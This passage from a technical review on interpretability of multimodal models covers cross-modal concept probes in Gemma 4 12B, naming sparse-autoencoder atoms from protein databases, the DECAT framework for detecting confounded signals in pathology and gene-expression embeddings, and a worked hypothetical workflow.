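Analysts can use examples from two modalities to test whether an existing model represents a concept the same way in both. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) used 40 images and 40 sounds to define each of 31 concepts, including cow, siren and door knock. The models they studied also process text, but the concept definitions don't depend on it.

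The main model tested was Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate image or audio encoder and receives image patches and audio frames almost directly. A linear classifier on its input vectors identified the concept in 8.4% of images and 5.2% of sounds, compared with 3.2% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 95.5% for images at layer 21 and 87.7% for sounds at layer 6, but accuracy for sounds fell to 36.1% by the last layer. A concept vector for a siren's sound could therefore work well in an early layer and poorly in a late one.

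Accuracy can be high in both modalities even if they don't share directions. Ogata and Nakashima compared the 20 directions along which the images vary most with the 20 for sounds, on a scale where identical sets score 1. The average over layers was 0.15, compared with 0.06 for random directions. Images and text reached 0.53 at layer 19. So the model may represent pictures and recordings of cows differently, even if "cow" is easy to read from both. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on pictures of cows and apply it to their sounds.

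They also added noise to the vectors at the image positions, one layer at a time, and asked the model whether the thing shown was alive. Noise in any layer up to 22 reduced accuracy to about 64.5%, the same as always giving the more common answer. From layer 24 on, accuracy stayed at 95% or higher, so the model no longer needed the image positions for this question. An analyst who ablates a concept at the image positions in these later layers would find no effect, even if the concept had determined the answer earlier. The effect was much weaker for sounds.

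The images and sounds match only by category. A photograph of one cow and the mooing of another can't be used to test whether the model connects a large animal with a deep voice. That would require recordings of the same event, such as video with its soundtrack.

### Names from an expert database

Experts have already annotated many scientific datasets. *InterPLM* (2024) applies SAEs to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than human language. It names the SAEs' atoms by comparing the positions where they activate with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database. For example, an atom that activates mainly on the parts of proteins that bind zinc would be named "zinc binding".

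Per layer, 2,548 atoms matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with 46 neurons. *InterPLM* presents this as strong evidence for superposition. Part of the difference may be due to the number of candidates, because SAEs usually have many more atoms than a layer has neurons. *InterPLM* also finds atoms for single amino acids in randomised embeddings, so a match with Swiss-Prot may reflect the data rather than the model, as with Heap and colleagues' randomised language models. Steering with the atoms provides evidence that doesn't depend on Swiss-Prot, because it changes the model's predictions.

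Like any vocabulary, a database has gaps, but these can be informative. If an atom for zinc binding activates on a protein that isn't annotated as zinc-binding, either the atom is imprecise or the annotation is missing. *InterPLM* found missing annotations this way, but it studied a single modality, so its results don't show whether two modalities share an atom.

### When a shared signal isn't shared biology

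Even a correctly named shared atom may reflect how researchers collected the data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and embeddings of microscope images can cluster by hospital more than by tissue type. If the same hospitals also differ in how they measure gene expression, both modalities contain information about the hospital, and encoding it helps the model match pairs during training.

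Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, propose a diagnostic framework called DECAT for this problem. Given a model's embeddings and an outcome to predict, DECAT classifies the predictive signal as shared, modality-specific, spurious or absent. It uses five measurements and compares each with the values obtained after random shuffling, so that a result counts only if it exceeds what chance produces:

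| What it measures | What the shuffling breaks |
|---|---|
| Agreement between a patient's two embeddings | Which patient each embedding belongs to |
| Agreement between typical examples in the two modalities | Which patient each embedding belongs to |
| Whether the signal is in the shared or the specific part | Patients' outcomes |
| Whether the prediction carries over to other groups of patients | Patients' outcomes |
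| Whether it stays stable when the mix of patients changes | Which group each patient belongs to |

An unstable signal counts as spurious regardless of which part contains it. A stable signal that carries over counts as shared or modality-specific, depending on the third measurement. DECAT reports the second measurement but doesn't use it to classify the signal, and it returns "indeterminate" when the evidence is insufficient.

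Steiner and colleagues compared four classes of model. CCA (canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated directions) and a CLIP-style model produce one embedding per modality. JIVE, a linear method, and DisentangledSSL produce separate shared and modality-specific parts. On artificial data where the source of the signal was known, DECAT identified it at the following rates. The ranges cover different signal strengths and settings. The first three rows exclude weak signals, except for shared signals in CCA and CLIP.

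| True source | CCA | CLIP | JIVE | DisentangledSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 95–98% | 95–98% | 88–96% | 37–86% |
| Images only | 0% | 0% | 92–96% | 22–94% |
| Confounder, such as the hospital | 23–45% | 58–83% | 23–45% | 58–83% |
| None | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

The zeros follow from DECAT's design. When the embeddings have no separate parts, DECAT skips the third measurement and treats any stable signal as shared. Steiner and colleagues describe the resulting errors as a property of the embeddings, but an analyst could check whether the other modality's embedding predicts the same outcome. An SAE with shared and single-modality atoms might also supply the missing parts, though Steiner and colleagues didn't test this.

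The next test used microscope images and gene expression from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. CCA and CLIP led to false claims of shared signal in 83–84% of the cases where there was none. With strong separation, DisentangledSSL reduced this to 12% and detected 92–100% of the signals specific to gene expression. With weak separation, it detected none of them, although weaker separation had worked better on the artificial data, so the right setting can't be taken from a simulation.

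These real-data figures are not fully independent of the models being tested, because the "shared" and "expression-specific" outcomes came from two of them, CCA and JIVE. The figures show that the framework behaves as expected, but not that the parts correspond to biology. Separation also made the framework's results less conclusive, with 51–69% of those for DisentangledSSL indeterminate.

The results on real outcomes are more informative. The CLIP-style model's image embeddings seemed to predict a tumour's number of mutations, but the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.24 when Steiner and colleagues compared only patients with the same type of cancer. Much of the prediction came from recognising the cancer type. DECAT flagged this problem without being given the cancer types. Cancer type is a real biological property, so "spurious" here means that the prediction may fail for a different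 mix of patients.

DECAT can detect a confounder only if it differs between patient groups. In simulations where it didn't, DECAT identified 4–5% of confounded signals, and the proportion of confounded signals called shared with CCA and CLIP embeddings rose from 22% to 72%.

### An image and gene-expression model, step by step

Suppose a dual encoder has learned to match microscope images of tumours to gene expression from the same patients, and an analyst wants to know which concepts the two kinds of data share. The names and numbers below are invented.

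1. Set aside groups of patients from hospitals that played no part in training. Steiner and colleagues tested evaluation on separate groups with this kind of data, but on whole embeddings and not on atoms.

2. Train one SAE on both sets of embeddings with an alignment term, or train two and match their atoms by correlation. The supporting experiments used images and text, so success with gene expression is a conjecture. A decomposition like the one in *COMET* is a quick first check for shared directions.

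3. Compute each atom's modality score and pick an atom near 0.5 as a candidate for a shared concept. The formula applies to any two modalities, but whether the scores separate as clearly as in image-text models is unknown.

4. Name the atom separately in each modality. Pathologists look at the images that activate it and describe clusters of small, dark immune cells. On the expression side, the analyst checks which genes are most active in the profiles that activate it and finds genes known from T cells, a type of immune cell. The two descriptions agree on "immune cells in the tumour". *InterPLM* supports naming from a database for proteins, and applying it to gene expression is an extrapolation.

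5. Look for a partner before calling an atom modality-specific. An atom for unstable chromosomes may activate only for expression profiles, which is plausible because such changes may have no specific visible sign. But an image atom that activates for the same patients would suggest a modality split. The split itself is well documented for images and text.

6. Repeat the comparison within each type of cancer and each hospital. Suppose an image atom and an expression atom are each active in 80% of patients with one cancer and 20% of those with another, and are unrelated within each cancer. With equal numbers of patients, their correlation is 0.36 overall and 0 within either group, so only the cancer type connects them. Steiner and colleagues confirmed this kind of confounding for predictions. Checking single atoms for it is an untested extension.

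7. Remove the atom from the image embeddings and measure how often the model still finds the right expression profile, compared with removing random atoms of similar strength. If performance drops, the model uses the atom for matching. Then test the name by editing the immune cells out of an image, provided that pathologists find the edited tissue realistic.
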